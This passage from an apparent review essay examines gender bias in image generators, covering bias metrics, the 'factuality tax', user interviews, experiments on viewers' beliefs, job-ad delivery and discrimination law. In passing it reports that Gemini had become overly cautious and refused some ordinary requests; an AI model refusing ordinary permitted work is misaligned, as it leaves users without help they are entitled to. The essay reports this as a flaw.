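For example, suppose women are 10% of the surgeons a generator depicts and none of the signers of the US Declaration of Independence. Its bias score, the average deviation from an even split, is 45 points. The developer then adds a hidden instruction to show women and men equally often, and the score falls to zero. But half the signers are now wrongly shown as women, since all 56 were men.

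Castleman and Korolova call this loss of accuracy a "factuality tax", a term from a 2024 paper by Wan and other co-authors, separate from the survey. In that paper, Wan and co-authors checked whether the gender of the generated people was accurate, and found that instructions to diversify the output can make it less factual. An even split can't reveal this because it doesn't show which images should be balanced.

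Google's Gemini drew wide attention to the problem in February 2024. When users asked for historical figures, such as a US senator from the 1800s or a German soldier from 1943, some of the results showed women and people of colour, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Google paused Gemini's generation of people and said it had tuned the product to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests. Wan and colleagues cite the episode as a clear example of how current methods for reducing bias fall short.

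These mistakes are mainly a failure of service to anyone who wants an accurate picture, whatever their gender. They could also mislead people about the past. A picture of a nineteenth-century Senate with many women hides that the Senate had none, even though the measure that produced it was intended to help women.

None of this is a good argument against diversifying the surgeons, but the instruction to do so should apply only when the prompt leaves gender open. An audit should test both kinds of prompt and report gender balance for the open prompts and factual accuracy for the others. A single average could hide a decline in one measure if the other improved.

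### What users objected to

Detectors and accuracy scores measure problems that researchers anticipated. Ghosh and colleagues (2024) instead asked people what they thought of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They collected rankings from 133 crowdworkers and interviewed 14 users of the model.

Each crowdworker saw 50 images generated from a prompt for a photo of "a person". They chose 20 and arranged them in rows from most to least like what they had expected. The researchers compared these rankings with how similar each image was, on average, to the other 49. The image that appeared most often in the top two rows ranked only 40th for similarity. The third most similar image appeared in 74 arrangements, mostly in the bottom two rows.

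Ghosh and colleagues conclude that users' expectations differ greatly from what the model produces. That seems broadly right, but they treat the image most similar to Stable Diffusion's other outputs as its closest match to the prompt, which similarity alone doesn't show. The task also required every participant to rank some images lowest. Images that users don't expect also aren't necessarily harmful.

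The interviews provide more information about harm. The participants were eight women, three men and three non-binary people from 12 countries. Most looked at images generated from prompts that gave their nationality, with and without their gender. Several women were surprised by how few women they saw when the prompt used "person" without a gender. A participant from Bangladesh asked whether the interviewer had shown her the results for "man" by mistake.

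Participants reacted most strongly to sexualised images. Stable Diffusion replaces an image with a black square if its filter classifies the image as NSFW. Eight of the 50 images for "woman from Venezuela" were black squares. The Venezuelan participant was so angry that she couldn't talk about it for the first few minutes of the ranking task. She also objected to the images the filter had let through, some of which showed women without clothes, and said that women in Venezuela don't walk around like that. A Mexican participant made a similar complaint, although only one of her 50 images was a black square.

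With 50 images, the true rate for Venezuelan women could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. An auditor would also need the rate for "man from Venezuela" to show a gender difference. A black square shows only that the filter blocked an image, so some of the hidden pictures may have been harmless. A filter that over-flags women from some countries can distort the metric, and it can also cause offence. Participants were angry to learn that the filter had blocked pictures of people from their country as too sexual to show.

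The three non-binary participants said the images for "person of nonbinary gender" looked like women with a few masculine features, a problem that most gender metrics can't detect. One called the images "women-lite". Another worried that image generators were codifying socially constructed ideas of gender. Ghosh and colleagues checked the resemblance by comparing the images with those for "woman" and "man". The similarity scores were 0.64–0.78 for women and 0.38–0.46 for men, which supports the participants' impression.

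One of the three also said that the images for non-binary people from the UK all looked the same. The study's similarity scores don't support this well, although Ghosh and colleagues believe they confirm it. The scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 within that set, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for "person", so by this measure the non-binary images were slightly more varied. The participant may have noticed similarities in faces or styling that the measure doesn't capture.

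Fourteen interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and Ghosh and colleagues don't treat the participants as representative of their countries. The interviews are still the most direct evidence here that some people feel demeaned by generated images. They also identify harms that an auditor could test for in a larger group.

Studies that compare only women and men leave out non-binary people, including from measures of sexualised depiction. Ungless and co-authors, cited in Wan and colleagues' survey, studied a generator's tendency to produce NSFW images of people who aren't cisgender (those whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth). Comparing flag rates for women and men doesn't measure this tendency.

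Gender accuracy has the same gap, because a classifier with two labels can't mark a request for a non-binary person as correct. The classifier would probably label most of the "women-lite" faces as women. If an auditor counted these faces when scoring a generator that usually draws too many men, the bias score would improve, even though the non-binary participants didn't recognise themselves in the pictures.

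## Whether biased images change what viewers believe

A girl who sees ten pictures of male surgeons might come to think of surgery as a man's job, or she might forget the pictures within a minute. Counts and association scores can't show which of these happens. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to see different images, then give everyone the same questions or test.

The results conflict. Pictures that show mostly men in an occupation seem to make viewers think of it as more male, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that these pictures strengthen automatic associations between gender and ability.

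### Explicit and implicit bias

Explicit bias is what people report when asked directly, for example when they estimate what percentage of accountants are men. Implicit bias is an automatic association, which psychologists infer from how quickly people respond. Psychologists developed these indirect measures because people sometimes hide their biases or don't know about them.

The best-known measure is the implicit association test (IAT), the timed sorting task on which Wang and colleagues based their test for images. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, used a version about gender and brilliance. In one part of it, words for men ("he", "man") share a key with words for brilliance ("genius", "brainiac"), while words for women share the other key with words for friendliness. In another part the pairings swap, so that women and brilliance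 share a key. Someone who associates brilliance with men should be slower after the swap. The score is

$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{women + brilliance}} - \bar{t}_{\text{men + brilliance}}}{s}$$

where each $\bar{t}$ is the participant's average reaction time with that pairing and $s$ is the standard deviation of their reaction times. If someone averages 700 milliseconds with the stereotypical pairing and 760 with the other, and $s$ is 300, their score is 0.20. Zero means no difference.

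The score is relative, so part of it could come from associating women with friendliness. Sim and colleagues think this part is small, because the link between men and brilliance also appears when researchers replace friendliness with other traits, such as being funny or creative.

### Beliefs about who does a job

The evidence is strongest for explicit beliefs about particular occupations. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of ordinary Google results, not generated images. They ran the experiment in March 2022, and 423 US adults completed it. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each. A second group searched Google News and uploaded written descriptions. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they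 most associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

People who searched for images gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from zero than those of text searchers or controls, whose ratings were almost identical. The difference is small on a scale two points wide, but very unlikely to be due to chance. It was much larger for some occupations. For example, text searchers rated "model" at −0.32, while image searchers rated it at −0.62.

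Images probably had more effect than text because they nearly always show a gender, while a written description can leave it out. When Guilbeault and colleagues compared only uploads that specified a gender, ratings were still stronger after images (0.41) than after text (0.35). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose what to upload, and those who chose gendered descriptions may have differed from the rest.

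Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, did use generated images. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 100 headshots of a financial manager. Human observers classified 85 of the results as White men, 11 as White women and the other 4 as people who weren't White. The experiment had 100 participants and three stages:

1. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager.
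2. Half the participants then saw 100 sets of three generated financial managers, for 1.5 seconds per set. The other half saw fractals, which are abstract patterns.
3. Everyone repeated the first stage.

| Share of choices | Generated managers: before | Generated managers: after | Fractals: before | Fractals: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| All men | 53.7% | 58.4% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
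| All White people | 47.3% | 52.6% | 44.1% | 42.6% |

Glickman and Sharot report the figures for each of the six groups, and the last two rows are sums of those figures. Choices of White men rose by about 7 percentage points more among exposed participants than among controls. With only 50 exposed participants and 50 controls, the 95% confidence interval is 1 to 13 points.

It is unclear how much of this shift concerns gender. The overall share rose by 4.7 points for men and 5.3 points for White people. Choices of White women and Black men both fell slightly, so participants seem to have moved towards White men in particular. The main analysis compares White men with each of the other five groups, so the rise for all men has no significance test of its own.

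The choices also aren't estimates of who makes up the workforce. Someone who thought White men were only slightly more likely than anyone else to be financial managers could reasonably click on a White man every time. So a rise from 32% to 38% doesn't mean that participants came to believe 38% of financial managers are White men.

In a third experiment, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*) showed people six generated images of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Each set had either six men or three men and three women. Both sets included one person from each of six racial groups, so a difference in race can't explain the results. Participants then estimated what percentage of people in that occupation in the US are men. A separate group of 135 people gave estimates without seeing any images.

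Compared with people who saw no images, people who saw six men gave significantly higher estimates, and people who saw the balanced set gave significantly lower ones. The all-male sets were realistic for Stable Diffusion XL, the model that made them. About 91% of the accountants and over 99% of the tailors it generated were men. At those rates, a user who generated six images would get six men about 56% of the time for accountants and 97% of the time for tailors.

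AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an AI had made the images and others that an artist had. This made no significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that labelling images as AI-generated protects viewers from stereotypes, though labelling may be worthwhile for other reasons.

### Automatic associations

Results for implicit bias are weaker and less consistent. After the search task, Guilbeault and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test (IAT), which measured how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. Image searchers scored 0.11 higher than controls, a statistically significant difference. They scored only 0.05 higher than text searchers, which could be chance (p = 0.09). Unlike the explicit results, then, the implicit results don't show that images had more effect than text.

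Guilbeault and colleagues call these implicit results suggestive. They acknowledge that the test's reliability is still debated, and its scores were less stable than explicit ratings across their two preregistered studies.

Sim and colleagues ran the most thorough test with generated images, in three studies with 1,881 participants. The researchers told participants they were evaluating a prototype image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu, saw four images for each, and said how many looked like real photographs. The images actually came from a set the researchers had made earlier with Stable Diffusion XL. Six prompts were stereotypically male occupations, such as physicist and engineer, and six were stereotypically female occupations, such as nurse and librarian. The researchers varied the gender mix of the people pictured between groups. One comparison group saw only objects,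 such as books and phones, and in Study 2 another took the test without seeing any images.

The table gives the average IAT score for each group, with higher scores meaning a stronger association between men and brilliance.

| Images seen | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
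| At least three of four match | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical images didn't raise implicit bias. Both groups that saw them scored slightly lower than the group that saw only objects, and chance could explain those differences. The null result is fairly informative because the confidence interval for the fully stereotypical set excludes an increase of more than 0.16 standard deviations, or about 0.05 on the IAT scale. That is less than half the 0.11 gap between image searchers and controls in the Google experiment, though the two experiments used different versions of the test.

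Images that contradicted the stereotype, such as female physicists and male nurses, seemed more promising at first. In Study 1, they lowered the average score from 0.20 to 0.10 (p = 0.009). In Study 2, the group that saw them scored lower than the group that saw no images, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the difference from the objects-only group wasn't significant (p = 0.25). Sim and colleagues summarise Studies 1 and 2 as showing a reduction relative to gender-neutral images, which overstates the Study 2 result. In Study 3, the effect disappeared, and the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

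They suggest that Study 3 may have failed because people were exhausted by news about diversity programmes and AI in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the true effect is small and that Study 1 overestimated it. Pooling the three comparisons with the objects-only groups gives a reduction of about 0.04, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to roughly zero. The objects-only groups differed by 0.06 between studies.

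The subgroup results are inconclusive. Images that contradicted stereotypes were associated with lower bias among frequent users of image generators in Study 1 and among older people in Study 2, but neither pattern was significant in the other study.

In Study 1, Sim and colleagues also asked participants directly whether men are more likely than women to be brilliant. The images had no detectable effect on their answers.

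### Sexualised and idealised images

Most of these experiments vary only how many women and men appear. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) instead varied what women wore, using film posters made without AI. Each of 600 US adults saw eight posters of actresses in revealing clothes, eight of actresses in other clothes, or no posters. The researchers then asked participants whether women in media are "cast for their looks".

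People who saw the revealing posters agreed significantly more than people who saw none. The other posters made no difference. AlDahoul and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the revealing posters reinforced a stereotype. Someone could agree because they have come to think that actresses matter only for their looks, but they could also agree because the posters reminded them that the film industry is sexist. Asking how talented or competent actresses are would have been a better test of dignitary harm.

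In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated faces make real people look worse by comparison. In a simulated hiring task, 570 US adults rated applicants for a customer service job. Depending on the participant's group, eight of the profiles had unmodified photographs of real people, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces. Twelve other profiles had photographs of real people and were identical for everyone.

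| Ratings of the same twelve applicants | Others had real faces | Others had AI faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Hireability, difference in points | 0 | −0.15 |
| Trustworthiness, difference in points | 0 | −0.17 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and retouched photographs had no such effect. But Alvero and colleagues deliberately chose highly attractive AI faces, which earlier raters had scored an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the real photographs. The two sets also differed in polish and demographic mix, so the experiment can't show that attractiveness caused the effect, or that typical generated faces would have it.

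The experiment didn't test beliefs about women and men, and it gives only indirect reasons to expect a gendered harm. In the same paper, 37% of the faces from prompts for women scored as more attractive than the median professional fashion model on automated measures, compared with 23% of all generated faces. If generators idealise women more than men, real women might suffer more from comparison with generated faces. But the automated measures give conflicting results about which gender the generators make more attractive, and human raters found generated faces of both genders more attractive than photographs. An auditor could test whether women suffer more by repeating the hiring task and comparing the drop for female and male applicants.

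### The images people prefer

Even if images of female physicists and male nurses did reduce implicit bias, few people seem to want a generator that produces mainly such images. In Study 3, Sim and colleagues asked 525 people to choose how an image generator should depict occupations:

| Preferred policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the actual gender split | 44% |
| Show equal numbers of women and men | 32.4% |
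| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than men, if that helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerate the actual gender split | 1.3% |

Neither accuracy nor an even split had a majority. Women who had just seen only objects mostly preferred accuracy, while women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypical images leaned towards an even split. Men mostly preferred accuracy regardless of what they had seen. A user survey about the right reference distribution could therefore produce different results depending on the example images it includes.

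People's stated preferences may not match the images they pick. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults in 2024 and 2025. People made fewer biased choices when there was less stereotypical content to choose from, but awareness of the problem didn't stop them from picking harmless stereotypes. This matters in deployment because a user who generates four images usually publishes only one. The experiments are evidence about what users select, and don't show whether readers who see the published image change their minds.

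### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments probably differ most in what they measured. A picture of an accountant is direct but poor evidence about who accountants are. Someone who sees six men and raises their estimate of how many accountants are men has made a simple inference. Pictures of male physicists strengthen the link between men and brilliance only if the viewer also associates physics with brilliance and applies that to men in general, so it isn't surprising that this effect is harder to find. The IAT in the Google experiment was closer to its images, since it tested associations with science and the arts, the fields the occupations came from.

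The two studies also use "explicit" for different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. Guilbeault and colleagues asked about the gender of an occupation and found an effect, while Sim and colleagues asked about men's and women's intelligence and found none.

Participants' prior beliefs matter too, because stereotypical pictures give little new information to people who already hold the stereotype. Sim and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their null result. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues found a comparable pattern with race. When participants saw magazine covers showing only White models, they rated the attractiveness of Black, Asian and Latino people about the same as when they saw no covers, while racially diverse covers raised the ratings of Asian and Latino people. But prior beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because all-male images did raise estimates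 of how many accountants, mathematicians and tailors are men.

Experiments have found an effect with both large and small numbers of images. Participants saw 300 generated financial managers in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, but only six people in the one on accountants, mathematicians and tailors. Sim and colleagues showed four images for each of twelve occupations, 48 in total, and suggest that more exposure might have raised implicit bias. That is possible, but six images were enough to change an estimate in the other experiment, so the small number of images is unlikely to be the main reason for their result.

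A more worrying explanation is demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers are testing and answer accordingly. The experiments that found changes in explicit beliefs were more open to this:

- Guilbeault and colleagues asked about an occupation's gender immediately after the participant had uploaded a picture of someone in that occupation.
- Glickman and Sharot asked the same question before and after showing generated financial managers. The controls saw fractals, which gave them no hint about what to answer.
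- AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki had participants state the gender of the person in each image, then asked what percentage of people in the occupation are men.

Sim and colleagues gave participants a cover story about image quality, used a test that is harder to fake, and found no effect from stereotypical images. They also measured a different kind of belief, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from demand effects. A good test would show people images for an unrelated purpose, then ask about the occupations several days later in what looks like a separate survey.

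Such a delay would also help show how long effects last, about which there is little evidence. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their IAT after three days, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the controls. This suggests that effects may last, but the IAT is the measure they trust least. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long their effect persists.

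Repeated exposure could make effects accumulate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw the answers of an AI that was biased towards "sad". The share of people's answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. But seeing an AI's answer 300 times is more like being taught than like seeing a picture on a website. Sim and colleagues found that people who often use image generators report more sexist attitudes, but this correlation could reflect who uses these tools rather than an effect of using them.

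### What a harm hypothesis about beliefs can assume

These experiments support the fairly narrow assumption that adults who see an occupation represented almost entirely by men will think of it as somewhat more male soon afterwards. Suppose an accountancy firm plans to put six generated portraits on its careers page. A reasonable hypothesis is that visitors who see six men will estimate that a larger share of accountants are men than visitors who see three men and three women. The firm would need to test the size of the shift on its own page, where visitors may barely look at the portraits.

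The auditor should compare the options the firm is choosing between, such as two sets of generated images. If the firm is deciding whether to use generated images at all, the auditor should compare the page with generated images to the page with its current photographs, or with none. A difference between the effects of all-male images and fractals is weak evidence for either decision.

The hypothesis should not include the claims that stereotypical images strengthen implicit bias, change beliefs about women's abilities, or have effects proportional to a bias score. The experiments mostly compare extreme image sets with balanced or neutral ones, so they can't show whether reducing the share of men from 70% to 60% would change viewers' beliefs. Sim and colleagues did compare a fully stereotypical set with a slightly milder one, but found no clear advantage for the milder set. Results from adults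 recruited online also don't establish how a class of eight-year-olds would respond.

A change in a viewer's estimate isn't necessarily harmful. About 78% of US programmers are men, so a viewer who guessed 70% before seeing a set of images of male programmers and 75% afterwards has become more accurate. The change would still count as harm in an experiment where higher estimates are treated as more biased. The same viewer might also become less inclined to apply for programming jobs. That would be a better reason to object to the images, but an auditor would have to measure it separately.

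Asking viewers whether the images influenced them is a poor substitute for a comparison group. Glickman and Sharot had people work with an accurate algorithm and a biased one in a task about moving dots. The two algorithms influenced people's judgements about equally, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more.

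## From images to jobs and other opportunities

A biased image can deprive someone of an opportunity only if a person or system acts on it. For jobs, this could happen in at least four ways. A recruiter who has seen mostly images of men in a role might choose a man. A woman who sees only men on a careers page might not apply. An advertising platform might show a vacancy to fewer women because of the picture in the ad. A later AI system, trained partly on generated images, might treat women less fairly.

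Most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs. Applying it to generated images means assuming that people and software react to both in about the same way, which seems reasonable when the generated images look realistic.

### Recruiters

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested whether search images affect hiring choices. They picked four occupations that few Americans know: chandler (candle seller), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Their main hiring experiment had 130 US participants and four stages:

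1. Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job.
2. They saw a mock page of Google image results for each job. The people pictured were either 90% men or half men and half women, and chance decided which jobs got which mix.
3. They answered the first question again.
4. For each job, they saw a photograph of one male and one female applicant and chose whom to hire.

The two mixes reflected real search results. When the researchers searched Google Images for "person" from different countries, men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey and about half in Iceland and Finland.

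| Men in the search results | Said a woman was more likely to do the job | Hired the woman |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | about 64% |
| 90% | 31% | about 39% |

The last column is calculated from the reported test statistics. It matches the reported difference of about 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16 to 33). In a further experiment with 128 people, the gap between pages with 90% men and pages with 70% women was 33 points.

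The effects are large, but the task made them easy to produce. Participants had no CVs, interviews or references, and knew almost nothing about the jobs except what the pictures had just shown them. They also answered the same question about gender before and after seeing the pictures, which can create demand effects. After seeing the balanced pages, participants chose women well over half the time, and some may have been trying to look fair.

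A recruiter filling an engineering job already has beliefs about engineers and a stack of applications to read. None of the participants in these experiments did, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a real hiring process. A better test would have recruiters rate full applications.

The study of generated images that comes closest to measuring an effect on jobs is a simulated hiring task by Alvero and colleagues. Attractive generated faces lowered the ratings of real applicants, but the study didn't show that women's ratings fell more than men's.

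### Applicants

If biased images put women off applying for jobs, fewer women could be hired even if every recruiter were fair.

Some evidence suggests that images affect whether people feel they belong in a field. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) showed people search results for occupations with different shares of women and people of colour, then asked about their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging in it. Both shares affected the answers, as did the viewer's gender and race.

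Feeling out of place doesn't necessarily stop people from pursuing a career. In another pair of studies, psychologists looked at how photographs of science and engineering students affected people in those fields. When all the students pictured were men, women felt a greater threat than men did to needs such as belonging and self-esteem. The difference disappeared when the photographs included women. But the photographs had no direct effect on career intentions.

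In the best test of actual applications, showing a photograph of a male worker rather than a female one didn't change how many men applied. Delfino (2024), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, ran a field experiment within a UK-wide recruitment programme for social workers, a mostly female occupation. Recruitment messages showed a photograph of either a male or a female worker, chosen at random, and gave different figures for the share of past workers who had received high evaluations. Giving a lower share encouraged men to apply, and the employer hired and retained more talented men as a result.

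This null result is somewhat informative because changing the wording of the same messages did change men's behaviour. It doesn't settle whether pictures deter women from jobs held mostly by men. Men may avoid social work for different reasons than women avoid engineering, and one photograph is a weaker signal than a careers page showing ten men and no women.

Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, are more confident that pictures matter. They cite the argument, from research on recruitment websites, that job seekers look for people like themselves and are more willing to apply when they find them. Much of that research concerns people's intentions, which are weaker evidence than a count of applications.

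Their own data show what employers already publish, and so what generated images might replace. In January 2023 they collected Facebook job ads for truck drivers and nurses. Among advertisers whose pictures included people, 57% of those seeking truck drivers showed only men, and 42% of those seeking nurses showed only women. Advertisers with many pictures were less one-sided. Among those with at least 15 different pictures, including five or more of people, 83% of the pictures of truck drivers showed men and 71% of the pictures of nurses showed women, compared with real shares of about 92% and 88% in those jobs.

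A generator that drew only male truck drivers would make things worse for some employers and change little for others. An auditor who compared its output with an even gender split would miss this difference. Someone at the company also chooses the picture, and *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports that people who know about AI stereotypes can correct for those they consider harmful.

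### Advertising platforms

Online advertising could exclude women without changing what anyone believes. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever it has space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an automatic auction and shows the ad with the highest total value:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

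The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad.

In an invented example, an engineering firm runs a job ad that shows a man. The firm bids $10 per click, and the quality score adds $0.05 to the ad's value. The software predicts that a certain man has a 2% chance of clicking and a certain woman has a 1% chance, so the ad is worth $0.25 for him and $0.15 for her. If a shoe ad is worth $0.20 for both of them, the software shows him the job ad and her the shoe ad. She never sees the picture, so it doesn't discourage her. The recruiter may be unprejudiced and unaware that she missed the ad.

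Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that Facebook's software reacts to the picture in an ad. They ran ads with stereotypically masculine or feminine pictures, then ran them again with the pictures made so transparent that people couldn't see them. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. Viewers can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have been classifying them.

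*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) isolated the gender of the person in the picture, which that experiment didn't do. The researchers used voter records from Florida and North Carolina to build a target audience with equal numbers of women and men and of Black and White people. Within each campaign, they ran all the ads at the same time with the same budget. Some ads used stock photographs. Others used faces from StyleGAN 2, which let the researchers change a face's apparent gender, race or age while keeping most of the picture the same.

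They first advertised a career guide, then jobs in 11 occupations, including nurse, lawyer, lumber worker and AI engineer. The table shows how women's share of the audience changed when the person pictured was a woman instead of a man:

| Ad | Users targeted | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Career guide, stock photographs | All adult ages | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Career guide, stock photographs | 45 and under | +7.8 points |
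| Career guide, generated faces | 44 and under | +13.8 points |
| Jobs, generated faces | All adult ages | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The gender of the person pictured in a job ad had no detectable effect on how many women saw it. But picturing a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 percentage points on average. An ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a White man.

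The gender of the person pictured in a job ad may still affect who sees it. Pictured gender had an effect in the two campaigns that excluded older users, but not in the two that included them. Kaplan and colleagues found that Facebook showed pictures of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over, which could cancel out a tendency to show pictures of women to women. The obvious next test, which they didn't run, would be to show the job ads only to younger users. An employer who uses a picture of a young woman to attract female applicants might even reach more older men.

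Making a generated StyleGAN face look more female also tended to give it a bigger smile, so some of the 13.8 points could be an effect of smiling. Smiling is unlikely to explain all of it, because the stock photographs showed an effect in the same direction.

Rao and Korolova argue that delivery software can turn a small imbalance in an advertiser's pictures into a large one in the audience. They use the lumber figures to imagine 100 ads, 51 with White men and 49 with Black men. The audience would be 58.8% White and 41.2% Black, which they describe as a 2% difference growing to 17.5%. But by their own calculation, 50 ads of each would still reach an audience that was 58.5% White, so the imbalance in the pictures adds only about 0.3 percentage points. The example also doesn't apply to gender, since the same job ads showed almost no gender effect.

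Skewed ad delivery doesn't necessarily mean that women lose jobs. Kaplan and colleagues linked their ads to real vacancies but didn't track who clicked, applied or got hired. Some of the women who missed an ad may have found the same vacancy elsewhere.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to reduce such skews in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. Its system compares the people who see an ad with the people the advertiser targeted, and adjusts the auction when they differ. In early 2023 the system covered only housing ads, though Meta had promised to extend it to job ads. The system can't help a woman who sees a job ad and decides that the job isn't for her. Researchers are still working on skewed delivery. *Into the Unknown* (2026), for example, deals with reducing skew when some users' demographic data are missing.

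### Later AI systems

Generated images also end up on the web, where developers collect training data. If a generator produces few images of female engineers, a later model trained on its images might learn a stronger link between engineering and men. A company could then use that model to make decisions about people, such as which candidates to shortlist.

Simulations of the training step have had mixed results. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and co-authors replaced growing shares of the photographs in two captioned collections with Stable Diffusion images, then trained new models on the mixed collections. Bias didn't consistently increase, and on some tasks it fell. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot followed simulated models over many generations and found that training on earlier models' outputs can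 reduce fairness and the representation of minority groups, even if the original data were unbiased.

These findings are compatible, because a single round of training might do little damage while many rounds do more. Neither study examines whether the bias affects decisions about real people. For it to do so, a developer would have to keep the generated images in a new model's training data, the images would have to make that model more biased, and someone would have to use the model to allocate jobs or other opportunities. Most models trained on web images are never used to choose between job applicants.

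### Pictured people in discrimination law

In the United States, the people pictured in an ad can count as evidence of discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts job ads that indicate a preference based on sex, race or certain other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act has a similar but broader rule for housing ads. Under that rule, courts ask what an ordinary reader would take the ad to mean, whatever the advertiser intended.

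The clearest violations use words, as in the old newspaper columns headed "Help Wanted: Male" and "Help Wanted: Female". Legal scholars cited by Rao and Korolova compare these columns with housing ads that show only White models, because other readers can infer from both that they aren't welcome. A campaign with a hundred photographs of male drivers is much better evidence of a preference than a single photograph.

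The law is less settled for pictures in job ads. Rao and Korolova think the reasoning in housing cases could reasonably extend to them, and point to the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch, which agreed in 2004 to make its marketing more diverse as part of a discrimination settlement. A settlement doesn't create a binding precedent, however. Rao and Korolova also raise, but don't resolve, the question of how many women would be enough. If 8% of truck drivers are women, a firm with 20 pictures could show one woman (5%) or two (10%), but couldn't match the workforce exactly.

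If intent doesn't matter, an employer that publishes ten generated pictures of men in a job ad probably can't defend itself by saying that the software chose their gender. But an audit that finds that 90% of a generator's "truck driver" images show men doesn't show that any employer broke these rules, because test results aren't ads. Since the legal question is what message the ad conveys, even a ruling against an employer wouldn't by itself show that a particular woman lost a job.

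Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, draw on a different part of discrimination law. Direct proof that someone meant to discriminate is rare, so courts and agencies also look at proxies, features that don't mention race but are correlated with it. For example, rejecting applicants with "ethnic" names can indicate discrimination by national origin, and refusing mortgages in certain neighbourhoods can indicate discrimination by race.

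The audit uses three such proxies in its prompts: occupations, places and surnames. Examples include "a person from Baltimore" and "a person with the last name Charles". The researchers generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts with three models, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the apparent race of each person, and compared the results with US census data. The average total variation distance was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. This means that, on average, 31% to 45% of the images would have had to show someone of a different race to match the census.

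Mucher and colleagues also note that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", so a public school that required a supplier to meet racial quotas could get into legal trouble. Their audit therefore reports the gaps, and the school decides what to do about them. They argue that this is legally safer, but they don't cite a court ruling on an audit like theirs.

Only part of this carries over to gender. Occupation works well as a proxy because labour statistics give the share of women in each job, and many gender audits already use those figures for comparison. Places and surnames are almost useless, since women make up about half the population nearly everywhere and share surnames with men. First names indicate gender too directly, so a prompt for "Maria" isn't gender-neutral. Prompts about part-time work or career breaks might be closer equivalents, if reliable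 statistics exist for them. The constitutional argument also changes somewhat, because US courts review official distinctions by sex less strictly than distinctions by race.

The bigger difference is that the legal cases began with someone missing out on a job or a mortgage, and the proxy helped to show why. The audit uses the same method to detect a pattern, but when a generator draws too few Black people for "Charles", nobody named Charles has been refused anything. Mucher and colleagues do cite evidence of harm to viewers. They say, for example, that experiments by Sim and colleagues show that biased AI images increase implicit bias, but stereotypical images didn't increase it in those experiments.

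### Which routes have the best evidence

For gender, the routes rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. Recruiters' choices. This is the only route on which changing the gender of the people pictured changed who got the job, although the jobs weren't real.
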